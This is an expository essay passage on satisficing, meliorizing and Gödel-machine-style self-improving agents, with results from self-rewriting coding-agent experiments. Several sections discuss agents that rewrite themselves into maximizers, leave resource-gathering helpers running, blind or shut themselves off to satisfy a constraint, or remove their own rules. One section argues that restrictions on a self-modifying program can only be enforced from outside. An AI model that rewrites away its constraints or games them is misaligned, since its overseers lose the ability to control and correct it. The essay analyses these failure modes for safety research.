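Much larger losses are possible when the agent can take gambles. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10¹⁵ and the agent has found a plan worth 10¹⁶. Instead of simply carrying out the plan, the agent could choose at random, with probability 0.3 of carrying it out, probability 0.6 of doing something worth 0, and probability 0.1 of doing something worth −10¹⁶. The expected utility of this mixture is:

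0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵

The mixture meets the threshold exactly, so the satisficing rule permits it as well as the plan, even though the mixture gives up four-fifths of the plan's value and adds a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The rule would even permit a 60 percent chance of the plan and a 40 percent chance of the disaster, which also comes to 2 × 10¹⁵.

Arbital gives a milder version, with a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98. The agent can follow that policy with probability 0.97 and a worthless one with probability 0.03, since the expected value, 0.97 × 0.98, is just over 0.95. In general, if the policy is worth v and the threshold is θ, the agent can follow a worthless one with probability up to 1 − θ/v. Arbital suggests that people would be fairly disturbed to see an AI do this, even one with the right goals.

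The rule does not require or favor such mixtures, but it permits them, so it guarantees only an expected utility of at least θ. A satisficer can also approve a successor that gambles in this way. Forbidding the agent to randomize would not solve the problem, because a plan that depends on the weather or the stock market can have the same three outcomes with the same probabilities.

Simon's 1955 rule would have excluded the mixture. He required every possible outcome of the chosen option to be satisfactory, and two of the three outcomes here are not. But almost any real plan has some chance of failing, and Simon acknowledged that there might be no option that met his rule. He had given students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with probabilities they could not compute. They disliked that choice and tried to invent safer ones that the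 problem did not allow. A threshold on expected utility lets an agent accept ordinary risks, but it also lets a large enough gain offset a disaster.

### Attempts to repair the rule

One possible repair is a tie-breaking rule for choosing among adequate options. If the agent takes the best of them, it is maximizing, because the best adequate option is also the best option overall. If it picks one at random, it may pick the wasteful mixture. If it takes the one that reaches the threshold soonest, it is maximizing speed and may choose a wasteful plan. Maximizers need tie-breaking rules too, but they rarely face exact ties. A satisficer with a low threshold treats most of its options as tied, so its choice depends mostly on the tie-breaking rule.

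Under a more modest rule, the agent would reject any option if it already knows of a better one that takes no more effort. This excludes the mixtures in both examples. But the agent then has to compare options, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary, and it comes close to meliorizing.

Raising the threshold also reduces waste. At a threshold of 0.98, the agent in Arbital's example could not give any probability to the worthless policy. Simon's adjustable aspiration level would tend to rise, since an agent that easily found a policy worth 0.98 would raise its level from 0.95. But the new level applies to the next choice, and the current choice may matter more. The level can also rise too far, and if it reaches 0.99 when no policy is worth more than 0.98, the agent will search without success until it lowers the level again. Simon did not specify how far or how fast the level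 should move. An agent that tried to work this out by weighing the benefits of more search against its drawbacks would need the estimates that satisficing allows it to do without, and making them takes computing too.

Stopping at the first adequate option seems to work better. An agent that finds the plan worth 10¹⁶ takes it and has no reason to construct a mixture. But if it finds the mixture first, it takes that. How much it wastes therefore depends on how it generates options. If each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the first to reach 0.95 will be worth 0.975 on average. If most adequate options are barely adequate, the agent will usually take one of those. A designer who understands how the agent searches may be able to predict its results, but the threshold alone is not enough to predict them.

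All these repairs treat satisficing as a way to get good results with little effort. In *Acting and satisficing*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum looks for a defence that would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. He begins with a dilemma. If being good enough always justifies choosing an option, a seller with written offers of $150,000 and $160,000 for a house could reasonably take the lower one, which seems absurd. If it justifies the choice only sometimes, such as when a better offer would mean months of waiting and worry, a maximizer can explain those cases by saying that the seller is trading money for other things, such as time and peace of mind.

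Tenenbaum himself defends satisficing for long-term goals with vague limits. Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. One more second of singing never makes a noticeable difference to her training, so at any moment it seems reasonable to go on singing. But if she always does, she will never be ready for the race, an outcome she finds unacceptable. She can never identify the point at which one more second would be too much, so she cannot aim for the most singing compatible with running the marathon. She can, however, sing enough and train enough. Tenenbaum concludes that for goals like these, "enough" is the right standard even for a perfectly rational agent.

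Tenenbaum's defence does not rescue a fixed threshold on expected utility, which he rejects as too precise. He also grants that an agent with a complete ranking of its options should maximize, and the agent in the waste example has such a ranking. Mary has no complete ranking, and Tenenbaum accepts that her preferences are not transitive, which leaves her open to the kind of exploitation Gustafsson describes. Tenenbaum defers a general theory of risk, so it is unclear what his standard implies about a one-in-ten chance of disaster. His defence fits people, whose goals are often as vague as Mary's, better than it fits a program with a utility function.

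### Armstrong's argument and the game show

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different worry in the post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. An agent that maximizes U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. The expected value of U is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge, unless others penalize the agent for being a maximizer. This gives a satisficer that can rewrite itself an easy way to reach its threshold. It can turn itself into a maximizer instead of first working out a complicated strategy. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless designers find a very good way to forbid this change.

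One reader objected that a satisficer already over its threshold has no reason to seek a higher expected utility. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not be enough to reach the threshold. Another reader asked why the agent would need to rewrite itself when it could make the same decisions as a maximizer.

A commenter called BruceyB answered with an example. Sally is a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, and if she turns them down, she gets 10. Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will accept the 9, because by then 9 will meet her target. Before the toss, her expected totals are:

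- Staying a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- Becoming a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

She rewrites herself as a maximizer because only that meets her target. Leaving the decision about the 9 to chance would not help. If she accepts the 9 with probability q, her expected total before the toss is 9 − q/2, which is below the target unless q is zero.

The example works because Sally judges each decision separately, after she knows the result of the toss. If she judged whole policies in advance, she could adopt the policy of refusing the 9, which has an expected value of 9, and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this as support for his view, because a satisficer that chose this way would already be behaving like a maximizer. But it has to choose this way only when its target is too high for accepting the 9 to be an adequate policy. With a target of 8.5, accepting and refusing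 are both adequate, and Sally can stay as she is. Armstrong added that a bounded agent, which may be unable to work out every policy in advance, might become a maximizer as a precaution.

Sally could also solve her problem without becoming a maximizer. If she raised her target to 10 before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and again have an expected total of 9. But as a maximizer, she would have the advantage of not needing to know the rules of the game in advance.

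Armstrong's inequality assumes that the maximizer can find the best decision without using up anything of value. When evaluating options takes substantial resources, as in the more demanding version of the six-plan example, a satisficer may have good reason to keep satisficing.

One commenter thought the real problem was that a satisficer may build a maximizing helper to gather resources, then leave it running once the satisficer has reached its target. Nothing in the rule gives the satisficer a reason to switch the helper off. A designer might try to keep the satisficer attentive by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the target again. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could then blind itself or turn itself off, because its expected utility cannot fall if it receives no new information. He later considered agents whose targets also have an upper limit, and other researchers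 have designed agents around aspiration levels.

### Two readings of a threshold

Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity. A target of 9 paperclips can apply to the average number of paperclips or to the number the agent actually ends up with. A commenter on Armstrong's post wrote these two readings as min(E[U], 9) and E[min(U, 9)], where U is the number of paperclips and E is the average over possible outcomes. An agent that uses min(E[U], 9) calculates the average and then ignores any excess over 9. An agent that uses E[min(U, 9)] ignores the excess in each outcome before it takes the average. The difference shows up when the options are risky:

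| Option | min(E[U], 9) | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise none | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1 chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 9 | almost 0 |

Maximizing min(E[U], 9) is the satisficing rule discussed so far, with the addition that an agent unable to reach 9 gets as close as it can. All these options are equally good under this rule, even the last, which will almost certainly produce nothing. Under E[min(U, 9)], the certain 9 paperclips are best.

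But E[min(U, 9)] is the expected value of a capped utility function, which equals U up to 9 and stays at 9 after that. An agent that picks the option with the highest E[min(U, 9)] is therefore maximizing expected utility in the ordinary sense. Byron's bettor, who needed $200 by that night and gained nothing from having more, was a similar maximizer.

With the cap set at 2 × 10¹⁵, carrying out the plan is worth 2 × 10¹⁵ and the wasteful mixture is worth −4 × 10¹⁴, so the agent rejects the mixture. Capping also removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself. Since 10 paperclips now count as 9, her expected total is 8.5 whether she accepts the 9 or holds out for 10.

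But an agent that maximizes expected capped utility faces a maximizer's difficulties again. To be sure of its choice, it has to show that no other option has a higher expected capped utility. It also never has enough certainty. A 99.9 percent chance of 9 paperclips is better than a 99 percent chance, so it may keep counting its paperclips to make sure they are all there. Armstrong said that a satisficer with a target for its expected utility would not have this obsession. A capped agent can also waste value as long as it remains certain to reach the cap, because it is indifferent between a certain 2 × 10¹⁵ and a certain 10¹⁶.

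Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that their dispute was about words. Satisficers in Armstrong's sense tend to become maximizers, and agents with a capped utility function are maximizers from the start.

Arbital and Armstrong also define reflective consistency differently, and Sally's case supports both of their verdicts on satisficing. If her target is 8.5, she can approve a successor that chooses as she does, which is all Arbital's definition requires, though she can just as well approve a maximizer. If her target is 9, she cannot approve a successor of her own kind and prefers to become a maximizer, which is why Armstrong denies that satisficing is reflectively consistent.

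## Meliorizing

A meliorizer compares each new option with its current plan, so its standard rises whenever it finds something better. It therefore rejects the gamble that a satisficer may accept. For example, it will not give up a plan worth 10¹⁶ for a mixture worth 2 × 10¹⁵.

The most fully developed version of this rule is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). This program can rewrite any part of its own code, but does so only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

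### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a two-part program. A problem solver interacts with the environment using any existing method, even a poor one, and a proof searcher looks for better code. The machine's utility is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms that come with the initial program. Besides the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability, they describe:

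- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- rewards and costs, such as a rule that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives;
- the environment, for example as a set of probability distributions that might govern its responses;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the program itself;
- the utility function.

A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, because it is possible to write a program that prints its own code.

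Going through all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof needed. The searcher instead runs short programs, called proof techniques, that output proofs. A technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has read in the machine's memory, so every line is correct if the axioms are. Shorter techniques get more time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a technique six instructions long gets about a millionth of the search time, so the searcher takes roughly a million times as long to find the proof as that technique would take alone.

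Each technique can also propose a program that would carry out a rewrite. The searcher is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is expected utility from t₁ onward. If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its current program, including the search for other rewrites. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking a proof takes time, and the machine's memory keeps changing while it does so. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine confirms that t₁ has not passed, waits until t₁ and hands control to the new program. That program can replace the problem solver, the axioms and even the proof searcher.

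### Why the rule suits a bounded agent

The target theorem compares only two options. The machine has to prove which has the higher value, but it doesn't have to calculate either value. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the change, without calculating the exact gain.

The comparison also includes the machine's own computing. Suppose the initial problem solver is AIXItl, which must search through a huge number of proofs before its first action, and that pressing a lever in the machine's environment always brings a reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine will do better if it abandons the search and starts pressing the lever. Because utility covers the machine's whole life, the rule can also favour long preparation that brings later benefits. A machine with 100 years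 to live might prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware.

Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. Schmidhuber imagines a machine controlling an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm. The shops close at 8:30, so the machine has no time to find the best route to the supermarket. But it may be able to prove that setting off now is better than staying at home, and it can work out the route on the way.

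The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is an improvement according to the current one. A new function that gave enormous rewards for nothing would fail this test, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

### The global optimality theorem

A rule that accepts any improvement might lead an agent to settle for a small gain and miss a much larger one. Schmidhuber answers this objection with his Theorem 4.1. If the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

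In the proof, "do not switch" means keeping the current program, which includes the proof searcher. The value of keeping it therefore already accounts for every switch it would make later and the time needed to find each one. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

In the six-plan example, suppose the agent has evaluated the plans worth 40 and 55, each further evaluation deducts 5, and switching would end the search. A meliorizer that compares only these two plans will switch to the one worth 55. But if continued search would lead the agent to stop at the plan worth 90 after three more evaluations, keeping the current program is worth 75, so a Gödel machine would not switch. If each evaluation deducted 15, the same search would be worth only 45, and switching would be right.

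A proof of the target theorem also covers any changes the new program later makes to itself, because those changes affect the utility of switching to it. The machine therefore needs no separate rule for judging improvements to how it improves itself. But it must prove things about successors that rely on proofs of their own, and Löb's theorem makes that difficult.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the theorem to a different design for a self-modifying program. This is possible because Schmidhuber's argument requires only that the machine have a valid proof, however it found one.

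### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, but only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available resources and the initial search. The value of waiting depends on what the machine's own search could find in that time, so a poor search lowers the standard that a rewrite has to meet. If a far better program exists but the search would need a thousand years to find it, the machine may correctly prove that it should accept a modest rewrite today.

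The axioms also have to be true. Schmidhuber assumes they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the environment. A machine with false axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

Even with true axioms, the machine will miss some improvements. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a statement that a particular rewrite would help can be one of them. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make this limitation more precise in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. They consider a checker that always reaches a verdict on whether a new program would score higher than an old one.

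Suppose the old program scores 0. The new program can run the checker on itself, then output 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. Either verdict is wrong, so no checker can accept every improvement and nothing else.

A checker that requires a proof from true axioms never accepts a program that fails to improve on the old one, so its only mistakes are missed improvements. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many. A computer could list all the provable improvements by working through every proof. But no computer can list every improvement, because confirming that an old program scores 0 may require confirming that it runs forever. If the list of provable improvements lacked only finitely many, adding them would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

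This result does not show that the missing improvements are valuable, and it relies on programs that can run without limit. A machine with a limited life faces a more immediate restriction, since it can use an improvement only if it finds the proof in time. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. This seems hasty, because people often adopt improvements on good evidence that falls well short of proof. He acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues review self-rewriting programs that evaluate their changes by tests or estimates instead of proofs.

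Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥". The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse. The optimality theorem now guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. The relaxed version makes some proofs much easier. If a rewrite is certain to achieve the highest possible utility, the machine can accept it without proving anything about what further search would find. But the relaxed version also allows the machine to replace its code with quite different code that it has proved only to be no worse.

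### The asteroid case

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) object to meliorizing with an example in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and the agent's current plan saves none of the 7 billion people on Earth. The agent then finds a program that would save 1,000 people and make no further improvements. A meliorizer switches to it because 1,000 is more than none. Everyone else dies, even if a little more searching would have found a way to save them.

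Schmidhuber answers that the current plan may save nobody as it stands, but the value of keeping the current program includes whatever its ongoing search will find. If that search is likely to find a way to save everyone, keeping the program is worth far more than 1,000 lives, and the agent should refuse the switch.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff replied that this requires the agent to expect a better suggestion before seeing it. Under the Vingean principle, the agent has to judge its search from general facts about how the search works, without predicting the suggestion. Schmidhuber's rule does not specify how to turn such facts into an expected utility, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky meant when he called the rule underspecified.

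Suppose that continued search will either find a plan that saves everyone or save nobody, and that utility is the number of lives saved. The right choice then depends on the chance of success:

| Chance that the search succeeds | Expected lives saved by continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 million | Continue |
| 1 in 7 million | 1,000 | Either |
| 1 in 70 million | 100 | Switch |

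Almost any reasonable chance of success justifies waiting in this case, so a rough guess at that chance would do. But if the program on offer would save 3 billion people, the agent should wait only if the chance of success is above 43 percent, and a rough guess may not be enough.

A Gödel machine has no obvious way to guess how likely its own search is to succeed. Its expected utilities average over uncertainty about the environment and, in one extension, about unreliable hardware. But once the inputs are known, the outcome of the search is a logical consequence of the machine's code, like a distant digit of pi, so the machine cannot give success a 1 percent chance under the standard axioms of probability.

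### What the theorem establishes against the case

The theorem rules out the disastrous switch for a Gödel machine with true axioms. If continuing to search would save more than 1,000 people, the target theorem for the switch is false, so the machine cannot prove it and keeps its current program, even if it does not foresee the better plan.

The objection therefore holds against a meliorizer that ignores future search when it values its current plan, and against one that has to estimate the value of that search and does so badly. It does not show that a Gödel machine would make the bad switch.

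But the Gödel machine's way of avoiding the bad switch can also block good ones. Suppose it finds a program that would save 6 billion people. To switch, it must prove that continuing to search would save fewer than 6 billion on average, which requires an upper limit on what its own search will achieve. This is easier than a maximizer's task of finding an upper limit on the value of every alternative, because the machine only has to consider what one particular program would do in the time left. With a minute left, it might be able to prove that its searcher cannot finish checking another candidate, but if it has a year, it might have no way to find out what the search will produce except to run it.

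The machine needs a proof to switch programs but not to wait. If it finds no proof in time, it keeps its current program and all 7 billion people die, including the 6 billion it could have saved. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the switches the machine makes. A machine that never finds a proof, and so never switches, satisfies the theorem trivially.

Schmidhuber's supermarket example suggests a partial remedy. The machine could look for a rewrite that saves 1,000 people and leaves the search running. If the rescue takes almost nothing away from the search, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is an improvement without knowing what the search will find. It could then make small gains while still looking for a large one. The remedy fails if the options compete for something scarce. For instance, if the only rocket can either carry 1,000 people to safety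 or deflect the asteroid, the machine has to decide whether to keep it in reserve.

An agent that counts on future improvements might put off a task because it expects its future self to do it, and its future self might reason in the same way. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a model based on formal logic to show that, under a naive approach to reasoning about future selves, faulty reasoning can let an agent postpone something important forever. They call this the procrastination paradox. If a task has no deadline, an agent that trusts its future self too much may never start it.

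### Why a meliorizer may become something else

A meliorizer can approve another meliorizer as its successor. For example, a Gödel machine might prove that it should install a faster proof searcher and otherwise stay as it is. But the rule requires only that the new program be better than the old one, not that it be a meliorizer. In the asteroid case, the program that saves 1,000 people and then stops improving is no longer a meliorizer. Arbital points out that a meliorizer may also become a maximizer.

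Schmidhuber's machine can change its criterion of action directly, because the target theorem is part of the code it can rewrite. It can also delete its proof searcher. In his example, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, so it may remove most of its slower software, including the searcher, and would then never improve itself again. He expects that in many cases the useful rewrites are likely to keep the searcher and only speed up parts of it or change the order of its search, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

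This instability does no harm if the axioms are true and the utility function includes everything the owner cares about, because the machine then gives up its rule only when doing so better serves its original goal. But mistakes in either can make the instability harmful. If an axiom wrongly implies that a lever will keep giving rewards forever, a machine that deletes its searcher cannot recover when the rewards stop. An owner who relied on the machine to prove the value of every change also loses that protection, because the new program may follow a different rule.

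A designer might try to prevent this by adding an instruction never to alter the criterion. Zhang and colleagues argue that no such instruction can be completely secure if the program can rewrite the code containing it. They prove that a self-modifying program of the kind they define can reach any other program through some series of rewrites, and conclude that a guaranteed restriction has to be enforced from outside, by hardware, other software or people. Their proof uses a program that accepts every proposed change, so it does not show that a meliorizer would approve the same rewrites. A Gödel machine would still need to prove that removing the instruction was an improvement, but the rule does not exclude such a proof.

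Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that satisficing probably could not be fixed and that a bounded agent could not maximize, but that it might be possible to improve meliorizing.

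## Tests of step-by-step improvement in people and programs

In the asteroid case, accepting an improvement now means losing a much larger one later. Psychologists have studied this kind of loss in people and animals, and computer scientists have looked for it in programs that rewrite their own code. Whether step-by-step improvement works depends largely on what the agent measures when it compares options.

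### Melioration in psychology

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed that people and animals gradually shift toward whichever activity currently pays better. They called this melioration. According to *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, the theory measures how well an activity pays by its local rate of reinforcement, which is the reward obtained from the activity divided by the time spent on it. For two activities:

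dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

Here p₁ is the share of choices that go to activity 1, v₁ and v₂ are the local rates of reward, and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. Activity 1's share grows while its local rate is higher than activity 2's and stops changing when the two rates are equal. For example, a pigeon that gets 30 rewards from 20 minutes at one key and 15 rewards from 10 minutes at another gets 1.5 rewards per minute at each, so it has no tendency to change how it divides its time, even if a different division would bring more food.

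In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) had volunteers work for money in six procedures, each with two alternatives. Both alternatives always paid, but the size of the payment, or the wait for it, depended on the volunteer's recent choices.

Melioration can reduce earnings on a schedule of this kind. Suppose, for example, that option A pays 13 cents and option B pays 10, but both payments fall by 1 cent for each of the last ten choices that went to A.

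| Last ten choices that went to A | A pays | B pays | Average per choice if the mix stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A always pays 3 cents more than B, so someone who goes by current payments will choose A every time. If the previous ten choices were all B, then for the first six choices this person is ahead of someone who stays with B. The two are level after seven. After 100 choices, the person who chose A has $3.55 and the person who stayed with B has $10.

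Each choice of A brings 3 extra cents immediately but takes 1 cent from each of the next ten payments. Someone who knew the schedule would choose B until only three choices remained, then switch to A and finish with $10.06. Averaging payments over a longer period would not show a person choosing A that B earns more in the long run, because at any steady mix A still pays 3 cents more than B. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that the theory does not specify how long the period should be.

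Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argue that choices spread over time can be reliably worse than they need to be, even judged by the person's own preferences. Their examples include how often people exercise and how much they save. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* reports that many experiments have confirmed the theory's predictions. But melioration is harmful only if choices affect later payments in the wrong way, as when choosing the option that pays more now reduces later payments. Without that reduction, always choosing that option would be best.

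A meliorizer in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sense compares whole plans. If it knew the schedule, it would value "always B" at $10 and "always A" at $3.55, so it would not switch from B to A. The psychological theory describes a mistake that agents make when they judge improvement by current returns, and does not show that an agent with correct estimates of whole plans would make it too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

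Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites this code, but the model stays fixed.

At each step, an agent examines its own results on a set of programming tasks, proposes a change and writes a modified version of itself. The new agent then attempts the tasks. The researchers assume that an agent that scores higher will be better at improving itself, because rewriting its code is a programming task too.

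The system adds any new agent that runs and can still edit code to an archive, even if the agent scores no higher than its parent. It then picks an agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

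Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A meliorizer that judged agents by their scores would have rejected both and never produced their descendants. It might have found an equally good agent by another route, so we cannot tell from one successful run how much it would have lost by rejecting them. A Gödel machine could have accepted either ancestor despite its lower score if it could prove that the new agent's future was worth more.

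The researchers also ran the system without the archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. This version always modified the newest working agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent, so one bad change could hold back everything that followed. The comparison doesn't test meliorizing, because a meliorizer would have kept the parent when the new agent was worse.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

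In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (October 2025), Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues questioned the assumption that high-scoring agents are the best ones to modify. They described a mismatch between how well an agent performs now and how good its descendants become.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* runs several self-improvement methods and measures how closely each agent's own score correlates with the best success rate among its descendants. In the paper's 2026 version, the correlations range from 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the method and benchmark, with more weight given to agents that have more test results. An agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 7 to 20 percent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

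The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It adds up their test results and calculates the share they passed:

clade score = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent X passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 8 and 7 of 20. Agent Y passes 9, but its children pass 12 and 15. X has the higher score, but its clade (X and its children) passes 45 percent of the tests, while Y's passes 60 percent. The system is therefore more likely to modify Y next. It chooses by Thompson sampling, so agents with few results can still be chosen.

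In the published experiments, this measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's success rate. For this comparison, the researchers left out each agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, because including that branch would have used the best descendant's results to predict its own success rate.

But the clade measure is least useful when an agent has just been created. A new agent has no descendants, so the only evidence about its clade is its own test results. The system has to keep and modify the agent to find out whether its descendants do well. The measure is therefore better suited to choosing among existing lines of development than to deciding whether to accept a new proposal.

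### What the clade theorem assumes

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also define an agent's true clade value as the expected performance of the final agent that the search would select from its clade. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that knew these values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine.

In the model, the machine has a current program and one modified version. It keeps one, discards the other and modifies the one it kept in the next step. All later programs therefore descend from the program it keeps, so that program's clade value is also the value of keeping it. The best choice is to keep the program with the higher clade value, or the current program if the values are equal.

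The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters and that tests can be repeated under the same conditions. It also assumes that proofs use none of the machine's budget, that each modification uses exactly one unit, and that the machine knows its utility function completely. These assumptions remove much of the difficulty in the asteroid case. The theorem gives the right quantity to compare, but it does not show that pooled test results estimate it accurately.

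### A comparison with a greedier rule

The same experiments include a system closer to meliorizing. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, always modifies the agent with the highest score yet, so it does not build on a new version that scores worse. All three systems started with the same agent and were limited to 800 test attempts.

| System | How it chooses an agent to modify | SWE-bench, from 40.0% | Polyglot, from 20.3% |
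|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Highest score so far | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | By chance, favouring high scores and few offspring | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | By chance, favouring successful clades | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The greedy rule produced clear gains, though smaller ones than the other two. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, SICA solved two fewer than the Darwin Gödel Machine and four fewer than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. For an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent, a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, or four tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 attempts, which makes its result there harder to interpret. The three systems ranked in the same order on Polyglot, but the evidence that greedy selection does worse is still fairly weak.

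### Later tests of selection and acceptance

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite the procedure that generates their modifications, but in the main experiments the rules for evaluating agents and choosing which to modify stayed fixed. The median test score on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers was 0.71 with an archive and 0 without one. In the version without an archive, however, each new agent automatically replaced its parent, so this comparison has the same limitation as the earlier one.

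Another *Hyperagents* experiment shows more clearly that an agent's current score can fail to reflect how much it will later improve. The researchers took agents whose descendants had improved greatly on paper review and robotics, then moved them to grading solutions to mathematics problems. Both these agents and the original agent initially scored 0 on the new task. After 50 rounds of modification, the transferred agents had produced graders with a median score of 0.63, while the original agent's median was still 0.

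Most of the benefit came from the part of the agent that writes modifications. Transferring only that part gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that performs tasks. A meliorizer that looked only at grading scores would have had no reason to replace the original agent with a transferred one. But some of the zeros occurred because agents did not give answers in the required format, so the test partly measured how easily an agent could fix a simple fault.

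Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested selection more directly. They formed four groups of four agents and had each agent produce three modified versions through the same process. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average gain in any group. On banking tasks, existing selection rules, which use training or validation results, picked the agent with the largest gain less than 18 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. On coding tasks, they picked it more than 55 percent of the time.

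These figures measure how much an agent's descendants improve on its score. A high-scoring agent leaves less room for improvement, and if its score was partly luck, its descendants will seem to gain less. An agent can therefore have the best descendants without the largest gain.

The same researchers tried a stricter acceptance rule, which required a higher average success rate and allowed only a small loss on tasks the current version could already do. It kept the best candidate in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 15 under the original rules. But the original rules also kept more candidates overall. When the researchers adjusted for this, the stricter rule did better with one type of agent program and worse with the other.

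Their own method, Audit-Guided Evolution, is nevertheless close to meliorizing. It modifies the highest-scoring agent and accepts a new version only if it scores higher than its parent, or matches its score and runs more cheaply. It had a higher average success rate than the four existing methods in all four combinations of benchmark and agent program. On one set of coding runs, for example, it reached 73.5 percent, compared with 72.6 for the next best. The method also changed how agents diagnose failures and write modifications, so the result does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, but it does show that a strict rule can work well when the proposed modifications are good.

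The quality of proposals can also matter a great deal under the same selection rule. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade-based selection but gave agents more evidence when they rewrote themselves. An agent could compare its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another line. With the same number of tests and modifications, the new method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, while the original Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent.

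### Benchmark scores and expected utility

A benchmark score covers only performance on a particular set of tasks, not an agent's expected utility over its whole future. In the Mendel Gödel Machine experiments, an agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had improved by 27.1 percentage points on Polyglot did 3.4 points worse than the original agent on another coding benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements transferred better to another benchmark. Its best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2 percent.

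An average can also hide losses within the same benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested 16 modified agents, and every one solved some tasks that the original had never solved but failed others that the original had solved at least once in eight attempts. One agent's average success rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than the original's, yet it failed ten tasks that the original had solved. If the owner cared most about those ten tasks, accepting the new version would be a mistake.

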